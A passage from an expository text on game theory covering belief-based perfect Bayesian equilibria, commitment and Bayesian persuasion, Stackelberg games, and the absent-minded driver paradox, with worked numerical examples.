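The first period is different. Suppose player 1 never contributes in that period. To find player 2's best response, we still have to say what player 1 expects of player 2. There are two simple possibilities:

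- Player 1 expects player 2 to contribute only if player 2's cost is low. If player 2 does not contribute, player 1 concludes that player 2's cost is high, and a low-cost player 1 then contributes in the second period. In the second-period equilibrium that Vasal and colleagues select, a low-cost player 2 gets 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 in total from contributing in the first period and 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 from not contributing. A high-cost player 2 prefers not to contribute. The conjecture is correct.
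- Player 1 expects player 2 never to contribute. A contribution is then off the equilibrium path, and Vasal and colleagues' update rule leaves the belief unchanged after it. Contributing therefore has no effect on the second period, and it gives a low-cost player 2 an extra 0.8 in the first. A low-cost player 2 contributes, so the conjecture is wrong.

Player 1's strategy is the same in the solution and the failed guess, which differ only in the conjecture about player 2's strategy. The example also shows that these fixed points do not always involve randomising. If we start with the guess that player 2 never contributes, the best response is to contribute when the cost is low. That strategy is a best response to itself, so the procedure that cycled in the entry game stops here after one step.

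### Writing out the other players' plans

A more serious objection is that the player's own strategy appears in the objective only because of how we have written the problem. In the entry game, we could describe the second entrant by a complete plan instead of a belief. Let s_F be the probability that it stays out after a fight, and s_A the probability that it stays out after an accommodation. A weak incumbent that fights with probability y then gets

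y × (−1 + 2s_F) + (1 − y) × 2s_A,

which does not contain ŷ. The incumbent has an ordinary best response to the pair (s_F, s_A), and the second entrant has an ordinary best response to y. The equilibrium has y = 0.25, s_F = 0.5 and s_A = 0, exactly as before.

This objection is correct. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, and the ordinary Nash condition describes it once we write out every player's complete plan. The incumbent's strategy still affects the second entrant's choice of plan, but that dependence is now part of the second entrant's problem. ŷ reappears in the incumbent's objective when we replace s_F with the second entrant's best response to a fight, because that response depends on the second entrant's belief and therefore on the conjecture.

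We make this substitution because complete plans soon become unmanageable. With ten markets, the last entrant's plan must include an action for every possible combination of outcomes in the first nine. Each market can end in three ways (no entry, a fight or an accommodation), so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations. To solve for the incumbent's strategy in the first market, we would have to find all the later plans at the same time.

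A value function depends on the public belief instead of these histories, so we can work backward one market at a time, as in games where beliefs don't depend on strategies. But to look up the value of a fight, we need the belief that follows it, and that belief depends on the strategy we are trying to find. So when we replace the other players' plans with the value function, the player's own strategy enters the objective.

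Ouyang and colleagues use a third formulation, which treats the update rule as a separate unknown. Given an update rule, each player has an ordinary optimisation problem, and a further condition requires the rule to be consistent with the strategies. For the entry game, the unknowns would be y and the belief β after a fight. Optimality requires a weak incumbent to fight if β is above 0.5 and accommodate if it is below, and consistency requires β = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8y). The only pair that can satisfy both conditions is y = 0.25 and β = 0.5. The strategy and the update rule now depend on each other, and substituting one condition into the other gives the stage equation again.

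Summarising the past by beliefs restricts us to finding *belief-based equilibria*, the perfect Bayesian equilibria in which play depends on the public history only through the public belief. Vasal and colleagues call them structured, and Ouyang and colleagues call them common-information-based. Kreps and Wilson write that they were "lucky" to find an equilibrium of this simple kind for their game, because many games have none.

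In Kreps and Wilson's game, the belief alone no longer determines play if a weak incumbent gets less than 1 from each entrant that stays out. If it gets 0.6, for example, a fight that lowers its payoff by 1 is worthwhile only if it keeps out at least two later entrants. Kreps and Wilson report that entrants' strategies near the end of such a game have to depend on what happened in the most recent markets as well as on the belief. A value function of the belief alone cannot describe that behaviour, because two histories that lead to the same belief can be followed by different play.

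## What a deviation changes and what it leaves fixed

A player *deviates* by using a strategy other than the one the equilibrium prescribes. In the equilibrium of the entry game, a weak incumbent fights the first entrant with probability 0.25. Suppose one weak incumbent decides to fight for certain instead. This makes a fight more likely, but the second entrant can't tell from seeing a fight how likely it was. It therefore still uses 0.25 in Bayes' rule, and its belief still rises to 0.5.

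### Two versions of the update

In the stage equation, a player of type x chooses the action probabilities γ(·|x) that maximise the expected value of

r(x, a) + V(F(π, γ̃, a), x),

and the solution must agree with the conjecture γ̃. Vasal and colleagues compare this with a tempting alternative, in which the player maximises the expected value of

r(x, a) + V(F(π, γ′, a), x).

Here γ′ is the conjecture with type x's probabilities replaced by those the player actually chooses. A deviation changes only how often each action occurs in the stage equation, whereas in the alternative it also changes the belief that follows each action, as if observers could see the new strategy.

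In the entry game, only weak incumbents have a choice, so the alternative is the same as the commitment version. If s is the probability that the second entrant stays out after a fight, a weak incumbent that fights with probability y expects a payoff of y × (−1 + 2s(ŷ)) under the stage equation and y × (−1 + 2s(y)) under the commitment version.

Assuming that the belief update changes when a player deviates is a natural mistake, because it is nearly right for teams. *Equilibria for games with asymmetric information* (Anastasopoulos, 2016) starts from a team whose members have different information but the same payoff. They agree on their strategies in advance, so everyone knows how to interpret everyone else's actions. The update can then follow whatever strategy the team picks, and finding the best strategy is a maximisation problem.

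Anastasopoulos describes three "erroneous attempts" to extend this method to games. In one, each player maximises a payoff averaged over their own types, but a player who knows their type has no reason to care about the average. In another, each type chooses the action probabilities for all types. Different types may then want different strategies, and the solution depends on private information that the players do not have. The last attempt, the alternative equation above, avoids both problems but still fails to give an equilibrium. The correct equation finds the best action probabilities under what Anastasopoulos calls an "unperturbed belief update".

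The belief update F must stay fixed when a player secretly changes strategy, because the change can affect observers only through the actions it produces, and F already takes those actions into account.

### The decision problem of a player who might deviate

After a deviation, the public belief may no longer be accurate. If weak incumbents always fought, the correct probability of a strong incumbent after a fight would be 0.2, but the second entrant would still believe it is 0.5. The incumbent knows its own type, so it needs the public belief only to predict what the entrant will do.

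A deviation does not change what the player learns about others either. For a model in which each player has a separate private state, Ouyang and colleagues prove that, given what a player has observed, the player's belief about the others is the same whatever strategy the player has been using. In the public-good game, for example, player 1 learns the same thing from player 2's first-period choice whether or not player 1 deviated, because player 2 chose without seeing player 1's action.

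Once we fix the conjecture about every player's strategy, including a given player's own, that player faces a Markov decision process whose state is the public belief and the player's type. For example, if the conjecture is 0.25, a fight always moves the belief to 0.5 and an accommodation always moves it to 0.

Such a process always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, at least when there are finitely many periods and actions. A player whose opponents use belief-based strategies therefore loses nothing by using one too. This is why no player can gain by deviating from the equilibria that Vasal and colleagues construct, even with a strategy that depends on the whole history.

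The fixed update also lets us check deviations one period at a time. If nobody can gain by deviating in later periods, whatever the public belief, then a player who deviates today can do no better afterward than return to the equilibrium strategy, which is worth V at the new public belief. The stage equation ensures that today's deviation is not profitable either. This argument works only if the same public history leads to the same belief whether or not the player has deviated. Under the alternative equation, we would be evaluating V at a belief that nobody holds.

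### Effort that fools nobody

Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) studies a manager who works hard to impress future employers. The manager's output in each period is the sum of ability, effort and random noise, and employers see only the total. Competition makes them pay, in advance, a wage equal to the output they expect. Even the manager does not know their own ability, so it is not a type in the sense used so far. Employers still need a conjecture about effort to learn about ability from output.

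In a two-period example, everyone initially believes that ability is normally distributed with mean 10 and variance 1. The noise has mean 0 and variance 1, an effort of e costs the manager e²/2, and the manager does not discount the future. In the second period there is no later wage to influence, so the manager makes no effort. The second wage therefore equals the employers' estimate of ability.

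To form this estimate, employers take the first period's output and subtract the effort they think went into it, ê. What remains is ability plus noise. Since the two variances are equal, the best estimate lies halfway between this number and the prior mean:

second wage = 10 + 0.5 × (output − ê − 10).

Each unit of effort raises output by 1 and the wage by 0.5. The manager therefore works until one more unit of effort would cost 0.5, which happens at e = 0.5. Employers can work this out, so ê is also 0.5.

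| Effort | Expected output | Expected second wage if employers subtract 0.5 | Wage less cost of effort | Wage less cost of effort if employers subtract actual effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9.75 | 9.75 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 10 | 9.875 | 9.875 |
| 1 | 11 | 10.25 | 9.75 | 9.5 |

The last column shows the commitment version, in which employers subtract the effort the manager actually made. The expected wage is then 10 whatever the manager does, so the best effort is 0. When employers cannot see effort, they still subtract 0.5 and so underestimate the ability of a manager who makes none.

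In equilibrium, employers estimate the manager's ability correctly on average, so the manager gains nothing from the effort but still makes it. *Managerial Incentive Problems* compares this to a rat race in which the manager is "trapped" into supplying the effort that employers expect.

The fixed point is easy to find here because employers' conjecture only shifts the manager's payoff by a constant, so the manager's best effort is 0.5 whatever employers expect. In the entry game, by contrast, the incumbent's best action depends on the conjecture.

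With more periods, early effort affects more wages. If there are three periods, effort in the first raises the second wage by one half and the third by one third, so the manager's effort is about 0.83. Effort in the second period raises only the third wage, by one third, so effort falls to about 0.33. In the last period it is 0. Holmstrom shows more generally that effort declines over a career if ability is constant, because employers learn less from each new output than from the one before.

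The value of a commitment depends on who sees it and when. The commitment version gives zero effort only because the employers have already paid the first wage. If they could see a binding promise of effort before setting that wage, they would pay for the extra output. The manager would then gain e − e²/2 from promising e and would choose e = 1, the efficient level.

### Commitment in the entry game

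In the entry game, suppose the incumbent's owners give its manager a binding instruction before anyone knows whether the firm is weak: "If we turn out to be weak and the first entrant comes in, fight with probability y." The second entrant can read the instruction, but the first entrant cannot and enters as before.

If y is below 0.25, a fight raises the second entrant's belief that the incumbent is strong above 0.5, and the entrant stays out. A weak incumbent then gets 1 when it fights and 0 when it accommodates, so its expected payoff is y. If y is above 0.25, the second entrant comes in after a fight, and the weak incumbent's expected payoff is −y.

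| Probability y that a weak incumbent fights | Second entrant's belief after a fight if it can see y | Weak incumbent's payoff if the entrant can see y | Weak incumbent's payoff if the entrant assumes 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | −1 | 0 |

(In both payoff columns, a second entrant whose belief is exactly 0.5 stays out half the time, as in the equilibrium.)

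The owners can raise a weak incumbent's payoff from the equilibrium value of 0 to nearly 0.25 by choosing a probability just under 0.25. No instruction is best, because 0.249 is better than 0.24 and 0.2499 is better still, but at 0.25 the payoff drops to 0. The *supremum* of the payoffs, the lowest value that none of them exceeds, is 0.25, but no instruction attains it.

If the second entrant always stayed out at a belief of exactly 0.5, the owners could attain a payoff of 0.25 by choosing y = 0.25. The probability of fighting would then be the same with commitment as in the equilibrium, but the entrant's response and the payoff would differ. This outcome would not be an equilibrium without the commitment, because a weak incumbent that could count on the entrant to stay out would always fight.

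An instruction to fight with probability 0.24 has the same weakness. Once the second entrant has read it, a fight is certain to keep that entrant out. A weak incumbent gets 0.24 on average by following the instruction and 1 by secretly ignoring it and always fighting. The instruction is valuable only if the manager cannot secretly ignore it.

The result changes if the first entrant can read the instruction too. That entrant stays out if the overall probability of a fight, 0.2 + 0.8y, is above one half, that is, if y is above 0.375. The owners could then order the manager to fight half the time. This instruction would deter the first entrant by threatening a fight, whereas the earlier one worked by making a fight more informative. The incumbent would earn 2 in the first market. The second entrant would learn nothing and would enter, so a weak incumbent's total payoff would be 2.

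### Bayesian persuasion

Economists call the informative kind of commitment *Bayesian persuasion*. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's (2011) model, a sender chooses how to generate evidence about an unknown fact, and a receiver sees both the method and the result before acting.

In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both start with a probability of 0.3 that this defendant is guilty, so without further evidence the judge acquits. The prosecutor designs an investigation and must report the outcome truthfully. The best design always incriminates a guilty defendant and also incriminates an innocent one three times in seven. After an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is

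0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5,

and the judge, who is now indifferent, convicts. This happens 60 percent of the time, although the judge knows that only 30 percent of defendants are guilty.

The entry game has the same structure. A strong incumbent corresponds to a guilty defendant and a fight to an incriminating result, and in both cases the committed player mixes in as many of the other type as the observer will tolerate. But fighting costs the incumbent money, and Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. With this assumption, their model always has an optimal design, whereas the entry game has no maximum.

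If the judge sees the investigation's result but not its design, the prosecutor loses this advantage. A judge who expected the design above would convict after an incriminating result. The prosecutor would then secretly choose an investigation that incriminates everyone. But a judge who expects such an investigation learns nothing from it and acquits. In equilibrium the judge never convicts, so being able to show the design raises the chance of conviction from 0 to 60 percent.

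Kamenica and Gentzkow list several settings in which observers can see the method. A school can publish its grading policy, and medical researchers must register the design of a clinical trial before enrolling patients. American prosecutors must by law disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Even where a sender cannot commit, the model gives an upper bound on the sender's gain from any form of communication.

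### Stackelberg leadership

A *Stackelberg game* is a more general model of commitment. A leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and chooses a best response. The strategy may reveal information, as in persuasion, or it may be a threat or a choice of how much to produce.

Vasal's *Stochastic Stackelberg games* (2020) studies such a game over many periods, with a defender as the leader and an attacker as the follower, each with a private type. When the defender considers another partial strategy, the public belief about the defender's type is updated using that strategy, because the attacker can see it. The defender cannot see the attacker's strategy, so when the attacker considers a deviation, the belief about the attacker's type is still updated using the conjectured strategy. The attacker's problem is therefore a stage equation, with the defender's strategy given.

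Vasal mentions that the US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshals Service and the Los Angeles Airport Police use single-period versions of this model. The assumption fits them because they use the same strategy repeatedly. Someone who watches an airport for months can estimate how often the police check each entrance, even if no one announces the probabilities. The second entrant, by contrast, sees one incumbent respond once.

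A leader can always commit to its equilibrium strategy, so being able to commit cannot hurt the leader as long as an indifferent follower responds as in that equilibrium. In zero-sum games, where one player gains what the other loses, commitment does not help either, because a player can announce an optimal mixed strategy without losing anything.

### Imperfect observation and partial commitment

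The commitment version assumes that the observer sees the strategy perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing the leader's choice eliminates the leader's advantage.

We can see why by adding noise to the owners' instruction. Suppose the second entrant reads a copy that is accurate 99 percent of the time and otherwise shows a random number. If the entrant is already certain that the instruction is 0.24, it will attribute any other number to a copying error. The owners could then write 1 instead, and the entrant would still believe 0.24. The copy has no effect on the entrant's conjecture, so the owners are in the same position as a player whose strategy nobody can see.

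This argument depends on the entrant being certain of the instruction in advance. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* shows that Bagwell's result holds only for pure-strategy equilibria, in which no player randomises. Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium, which is close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. If the leader randomises, the follower cannot be sure what the leader has chosen and so has a reason to use the noisy observation.

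A similar disagreement exists about accurate observation that is costly to the follower. Morgan and Vardy (2013) found in *The Fragility of Commitment* that in many standard games, even a small cost leads to the same equilibrium payoffs as if the leader's action were unobservable, because a follower who is confident of the leader's choice has no reason to pay to see it. But Pelosse (2024) proves in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* that in a contest where the follower can buy a more or less precise signal, a mixed equilibrium fully preserves the value of commitment. Whether the Stackelberg model is a good approximation therefore depends on both the equilibrium and how well the follower can observe.

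Commitment can also be partial because the player may be able to break it. Frechette (2017) described an experiment in which a sender chooses a messaging strategy, which the receiver sees. The sender then learns the colour of a ball and can secretly revise the strategy. The message comes from the original strategy with probability ρ and from the revised one otherwise. When messages are unverifiable, ρ = 1 gives Bayesian persuasion and ρ = 0 gives cheap talk.

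Suppose the owners' instruction in the entry game binds the manager with probability ρ = 0.8. If a fight keeps the second entrant out, a weak incumbent fights whenever the instruction does not bind, which is 20 percent of the time. An instruction to fight with probability 0.06 adds 0.8 × 0.06, or about 5 percentage points. A weak incumbent then fights just under 25 percent of the time, so the second entrant does stay out after a fight, and the weak incumbent earns almost 0.25, as it would with full commitment.

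If ρ is 0.7, weak incumbents would fight at least 30 percent of the time, even if instructed never to fight. That is too often for a fight to keep the second entrant out with certainty, so a weak incumbent earns 0, as it would with no commitment. The threshold is ρ = 0.75.

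## A single decision-maker with the same problem: the absent-minded driver

A single decision-maker's beliefs can also depend on their own strategy, if they forget what they have done. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) illustrate this in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* with a driver going home along a highway at night. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and a driver who takes neither ends up at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and the driver cannot remember whether they have already passed one.

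A decision problem has *imperfect recall* if the decision-maker loses information they once had. Piccione and Rubinstein call the driver's version *absentmindedness*, which means the decision-maker can pass through the same situation twice without being able to tell the two occasions apart.

### The plan made in advance

The driver cannot plan to do different things at the two exits. Always exiting pays 0 and always continuing pays 1, but the driver can do better by tossing a biased coin at each exit. If the coin tells them to continue with probability p, they get home with probability p(1 − p) and reach the motel with probability p². The expected payoff is

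U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a coin once before leaving to choose the action for both exits would not help, because it only averages the payoffs 0 and 1. Randomising once in advance is equivalent to randomising at each exit for players who remember everything, but not for this driver.

### The belief at an exit

If the driver makes 300 trips with p = 2/3, they reach the first exit 300 times and the second 200 times. Three fifths of the exits they see are therefore first exits. In general, the probability of being at the first exit is

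α = 1/(1 + p),

which contains the driver's own strategy. The engineer looking after a machine with a hidden fault had no such problem, because an engineer who remembers ordering a repair does not need the policy to work out whether it happened. The driver has no memory of the first exit and can only infer from the strategy how likely they are to have passed it.

Piccione and Rubinstein first present the problem without randomization. The best plan is then always to continue. A driver following this plan thinks the two exits are equally likely, so leaving the highway has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 4 = 2, compared with 1 for continuing. But a driver who plans to leave at every exit never reaches the second, so the current exit must be the first, where continuing is better. The driver's reasoning keeps switching between the two plans, as repeated best responses do in the entry game.

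### A reason to abandon the plan

Coins do not remove the difficulty. Suppose the driver planned on p = 2/3, sees an exit and believes with probability 0.6 that it is the first. They now consider a new probability q, to use at this exit and at the next one if there is one. At the first exit this is worth 4q − 3q², and at the second it is worth q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q. The expected payoff is

0.6 × (4q − 3q²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3q),

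which is highest at q = 1/3. Changing to 1/3 appears to be worth 1.8, while keeping 2/3 is worth 1.6. Yet a driver who used 1/3 on every trip would average only 1.

The driver knew all along that they would reach an exit, and their preferences have not changed. Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between two principles. One is that a person should keep to an optimal plan unless their information or preferences change. The other is that a person should always maximise expected payoff given their current beliefs.

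### Two conditions for a consistent strategy

A driver who changes to 1/3 would want to change again. They should now believe with probability 0.75 that they are at the first exit, which makes 1/2 the best new choice, but that choice changes the belief too. A strategy is consistent if the driver would not want to change p after using it to compute the belief. The consistent value of p depends on which exits a change would affect.

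| What a change from p to q affects | Expected payoff at an exit | Best q | Consistent p | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This exit and any later one | [q(4 − 3q) + p(4 − 3q)] / (1 + p) | 2/3 − p/2 | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| This exit only | [q(4 − 3p) + p(4 − 3q)] / (1 + p) | 1 if p is below 2/3, 0 if p is above 2/3, anything at 2/3 | 2/3 | 1.33 |

In the first row, the derivative of the payoff with respect to q is (4 − 6q − 3p)/(1 + p), which is zero at q = 2/3 − p/2. Setting q equal to p gives p = 4/9. A driver who starts at 2/3 and revises repeatedly also approaches 4/9, moving to 1/3, then 1/2, then 5/12, and so on. Piccione and Rubinstein call this strategy *time consistent*, and it is the only one in the problem.

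In the second row, the payoff is linear in q with slope (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), as Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* also derives. The driver should continue for certain if the slope is positive and exit for certain if it is negative, so only p = 2/3, where the slope is zero, is consistent. At p = 2/3, exiting is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The plan made in advance was also p = 2/3, so it no longer conflicts with the choice at the intersection.

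Both rows use the belief 1/(1 + p), which the new choice q does not alter. The two payoffs differ only in the first term, where q(4 − 3q) becomes q(4 − 3p). This term covers the case where the driver is at the first exit, and its value depends on whether the driver will use the new probability or the old one at the second. In the entry game, a secret deviation clearly leaves the observer's conjecture unchanged. Here the conjecture is about the driver's own behaviour a few minutes later, so it is less clear that a deviation would leave it unchanged.

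The slope in the second row is U′(p) divided by 1 + p, the expected number of exits the driver reaches. A small increase in p at both exits changes the advance payoff by the sum of its effects at the two exits. A driver who considers changing only the current choice adds up the same two effects, weighted by how often the driver reaches each exit. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the general form of this result, which holds in every problem of this kind.

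An optimal plan therefore always passes the test in the second row, but a bad plan can pass it too. Suppose the payoffs were 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 at the motel. A driver who always exits gets 1, and continuing just once would mean leaving at the second exit and getting 0. Always exiting is therefore consistent, although always continuing would give 2. A driver who could change the choice at both exits would notice the improvement.

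### The dispute over what the driver controls

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) accept that the considerations before the trip and at an exit differ, but deny that there is any paradox. In their view, a driver at one exit can choose the action only at that exit. The driver knows that the same reasoning applies at the other exit, but can coordinate the two choices only before setting out. The second row of the table reflects these premises. The driver takes the choice at the other exit as given, and the two choices must turn out equal.

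The strongest support for this view is that tossing a different coin now does not affect the coin at the next exit, because a driver who will remember nothing cannot leave an instruction for later. *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), by the same three authors, also separates the shift in belief from the decision, using a passenger in a car that continues with probability one half at each exit. At the start, the probability that the car will leave at the first exit is one half. On seeing an exit, a passenger who counts exits as the driver does should lower it to one third, because trips that go further pass more exits. The passenger has no plan to abandon, so a change of probability without new information need not indicate bad planning.

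Aumann and colleagues had called control over the other exit a "mysterious psychic process". In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein reply that the driver will face identical circumstances at the next exit and will reason identically. They argue that it is just as mysterious for the driver to treat a change of mind as a single event that is no evidence about later behaviour. They find both assumptions plausible and neither universally valid.

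They also describe a driver whose change of strategy carries over to later exits. At each exit, a program computes the rational probability of continuing and waits for a keystroke. Typing Y carries out the result. Typing N erases the program and installs another, which continues with some fixed probability at this exit and any later one. If the program's answer is 2/3 and the replacement uses 1/3, a driver who assumes that they typed Y at any earlier exit expects a payoff of 1.6 from typing Y and 1.8 from typing N. The driver has a reason to replace any program except one that continues with probability 4/9.

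The first row of the table fairly describes this example, but the example also changes the problem. A driver who always typed N would type it at the first exit and average 1. One who typed N a quarter of the time would average 1.375, more than the original driver can get from any plan. The gain is possible because the new program carries information from one exit to the next, which the original driver cannot do.

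Another objection is that the 2/3 solution gives the driver no reason to choose 2/3. Schwarz (2008), in the draft *The Absentminded Driver*, points out that a driver who is sure of using 2/3 at any exit expects a payoff of 1.6 whichever probability they choose, and asks how they can then be sure of using 2/3. A weak incumbent in the entry game is also indifferent about how often to fight, but the second entrant's conjecture singles out one probability. The driver has to form the conjecture as well as make the choice.

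The two sides also disagree about the case where the driver cannot randomise, for example by tossing a coin. No strategy then passes the test in the second row, because a driver who always continues would rather exit, and one who always exits would rather continue. Aumann and colleagues do not consider this case particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest here, because a definition of rational behaviour should not require the driver to own a randomising device.

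### Other replies from 1997

Several other replies to Piccione and Rubinstein also support 2/3, but for different reasons. Gilboa replaced the driver with two agents, either of whom might be the first to act, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. Piccione and Rubinstein object that this by definition rules out control over the later exit. This game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues, with an average payoff of 2, which the driver cannot achieve.

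Halpern assumed that a driver who reconsiders the plan does so at the first exit. The driver then assigns probability 1, instead of 0.6, to being at the first exit, and re-choosing one probability for both exits gives 2/3 again. Piccione and Rubinstein ask why the driver should infer from wanting to change the plan that this is the first exit, but not from deciding to keep it. Halpern and Pass, in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, later had players choose their strategies before the game and commit to them.

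Battigalli (1997) took an intermediate position. The decision-maker may change the current action and any plans for situations that would never arise under the original plan. Someone in such a situation can tell that the plan has changed. In a situation that could arise under the original plan, the decision-maker has no sign of a change and will follow the original instructions. Piccione and Rubinstein think this suits a team with poor communication, but not every team. For example, an artillery officer who cannot see the enemy may still receive an order to fire from someone who can.

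Piccione and Rubinstein agree that a driver who can commit in advance should commit to 2/3. They remain undecided about how a driver who cannot commit should reason at the exit. One possibility they raise is to give up maximising expected payoff in such cases. In the standard theory of choice, a state of the world does not depend on the action, but whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what the driver did at the first.

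### Self-locating belief

Philosophers study the same question about belief in the *Sleeping Beauty problem*. A fair coin determines whether Beauty wakes once (heads) or twice (tails), and if she wakes a second time, she does not remember the first. When she wakes, how likely is it that the coin landed heads? "Thirders" answer one third, because over many repetitions, one third of her wakings follow heads. "Halfers" answer one half, because she always knew that she would wake and so has learned nothing about the coin.

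The belief 1/(1 + p) follows the thirders' method. Piccione and Rubinstein also find the halfers' method reasonable, but show that it can lose money. Suppose someone offers Beauty a bet at every waking that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A halfer who considers each bet separately accepts. Since she loses twice if the coin landed tails, her average result is 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 2, a loss of 45 cents. A halfer who reasons that accepting now means accepting at every waking does this calculation before deciding and refuses.

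The belief and the assumption about deviations must therefore be compatible. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies two combinations under which a plan that was optimal in advance always remains acceptable. The first, from Aumann and colleagues, combines thirder beliefs with *causal decision theory*, which counts only the effects of the present act. The second combines halfer beliefs with *evidential decision theory*, which treats the present choice as evidence about the choices at all similar moments, past and future.

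For a halfer, seeing an exit does not change the probabilities of ending up in the dangerous area, at home or at the motel. If one choice of q applies at both exits, its value is still 4q − 3q², and the best choice is 2/3. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) notes that this second combination selects exactly the optimal plans whenever all of a player's decisions look alike, as the driver's do. The combination would therefore reject the bad plan in the example where the motel paid 2.

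Thirder beliefs combined with evidential decision theory give a different answer, q ≈ 0.53. The driver's belief about which exit he is at now also depends on the q he is choosing, so he maximises an expected payoff of (8q − 6q²)/(1 + q). A commenter on the forum post *the absent minded driver* objects that this counts trips that reach both exits twice, although the driver collects the payoff only once. The formula gives the average payoff per exit seen, and maximising it lowers the average payoff per trip from 1.33 to about 1.28.

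In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer doubts that such comparisons can show which beliefs are correct. When the total payoff is the sum of separate amounts from each waking, a thirder who uses causal decision theory always does as well as possible, and a halfer sometimes does not. But a belief can lead to good decisions without being correct.

### Later uses of the two conditions

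Finding the best plan in advance can be very hard when the decision-maker cannot tell many situations apart. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues therefore look for strategies that pass the current-choice test. Methods that repeatedly adjust a strategy in the direction of higher payoff can find these in much larger problems, though the strategy they find may not be the best one. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extend the test to games with several forgetful players and prove that a solution always exists, whereas a Nash equilibrium in which players randomise at each move may not exist.

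The driver's belief formula also appears in *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025). In a version with two rounds, neither party can tell whether an earlier offer has failed. If the proposer makes a demanding offer with probability σ and the respondent accepts it with probability p, the probability that this is the first round is 1/(1 + (1 − p)σ). When σ is 1, this is the driver's formula, with rejection in place of driving on. The respondent has to use their own probability of accepting to judge which round they are in.

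## Solving backward over beliefs and forward over histories

The stage equation gives the partial strategy for one period if we know the continuation value V. In the entry game, V was easy to find because the second market was the last. In a longer game, the value of a belief depends on how everyone will play in later periods, and that play must satisfy its own stage equations. Vasal and colleagues solve these equations with an algorithm that goes through the game twice. The backward pass starts in the last period and computes, for every possible public belief, how the players would act and what each type would earn. The forward pass starts from the prior and computes the beliefs that the players' actions produce.

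### The model

The algorithm applies to games with a fixed number of periods in which each player has a private type. The initial types are independent. Each type then changes from period to period with known probabilities, which can depend on its current value and on everyone's actions but not on the other players' types. In each period, all players act simultaneously and then see all the actions. Payoffs can depend on all the types and actions. Vasal and colleagues assume that players do not see their payoffs until the game ends, because a payoff could reveal another player's type.

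Under these assumptions, the types remain independent given the public history, whatever strategies the players use. The public belief therefore consists of a separate distribution for each player. With ten players and two types each, describing it takes ten numbers instead of 1,023. Players also learn nothing about others from their own types, so for any given player, all the others have the same belief about that player's type.

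A strategy in this game could depend on every past action and on all of the player's past types. The algorithm searches only for strategies that depend on the public belief and the player's current type. Vasal and colleagues prove that these strategies can achieve any combination of expected payoffs that general strategies can, at least if players may choose their partial strategies at random.

This result does not guarantee that translating an equilibrium produces a belief-based equilibrium. Each player's new strategy is built from everyone's old strategies, so a deviation by one player in the original may correspond to changes in several players' translated strategies. The result is a reason to look for belief-based equilibria, but the proof that the algorithm works does not use it.

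### The update rule

The function F updates the belief about each player separately, using the earlier formula for types that change over time. The denominator of that formula is zero if no type that observers consider possible was supposed to take the action. With Q(x⁺|x, a) again standing for the probability that type x becomes type x⁺ after the actions a, Vasal and colleagues then use

π′(x⁺) = the sum of π(x) Q(x⁺|x, a) over all x.

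Observers who follow this second formula draw no conclusion from the unexpected action, but still allow for the possibility that the type has changed since. If types never change, the belief stays the same.

Bayes' rule does not require this choice, and Vasal and colleagues point out that another formula would lead to a different set of equilibria. One well-known alternative, the *intuitive criterion*, gives probability zero to types that observers can rule out from the public history.

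### The backward pass

The backward pass has four steps:

1. Set the continuation value after the last period to 0 for every belief and type.
2. In the current period t, take one public belief π and find a partial strategy for each player. Together, these partial strategies make up γ̃. For every player and every type x of that player, γ̃(·|x) must maximise the expected value of the current payoff plus Vₜ₊₁(F(π, γ̃, a), x⁺), given that the other players also follow γ̃.
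3. Record the solution as θₜ[π] and each type's expected payoff as Vₜ(π, x).
4. Do the same for every other public belief, then move back one period and return to step 2.

In the last period the continuation value is zero, so the belief update has no effect. Step 2 is then an ordinary equilibrium problem for a game in which everyone moves once. In earlier periods, γ̃ appears both as the solution and inside F, and all the players' stage equations have to hold at the same time. A solution does not always exist.

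The result is a table, θ, which gives a partial strategy for each player at every belief in every period. Vasal and colleagues call it the *equilibrium generating function*. In the second market of the entry game, the second entrant's rule is to enter when the belief is below 0.5 and stay out when it is above. For the first market, the table gives a weak incumbent's probability of fighting at each prior p, which is p/(1 − p) when p is below 0.5 and 1 when it is above. So far we have used only the value at p = 0.2, which is 0.25.

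### Why the backward pass covers every belief

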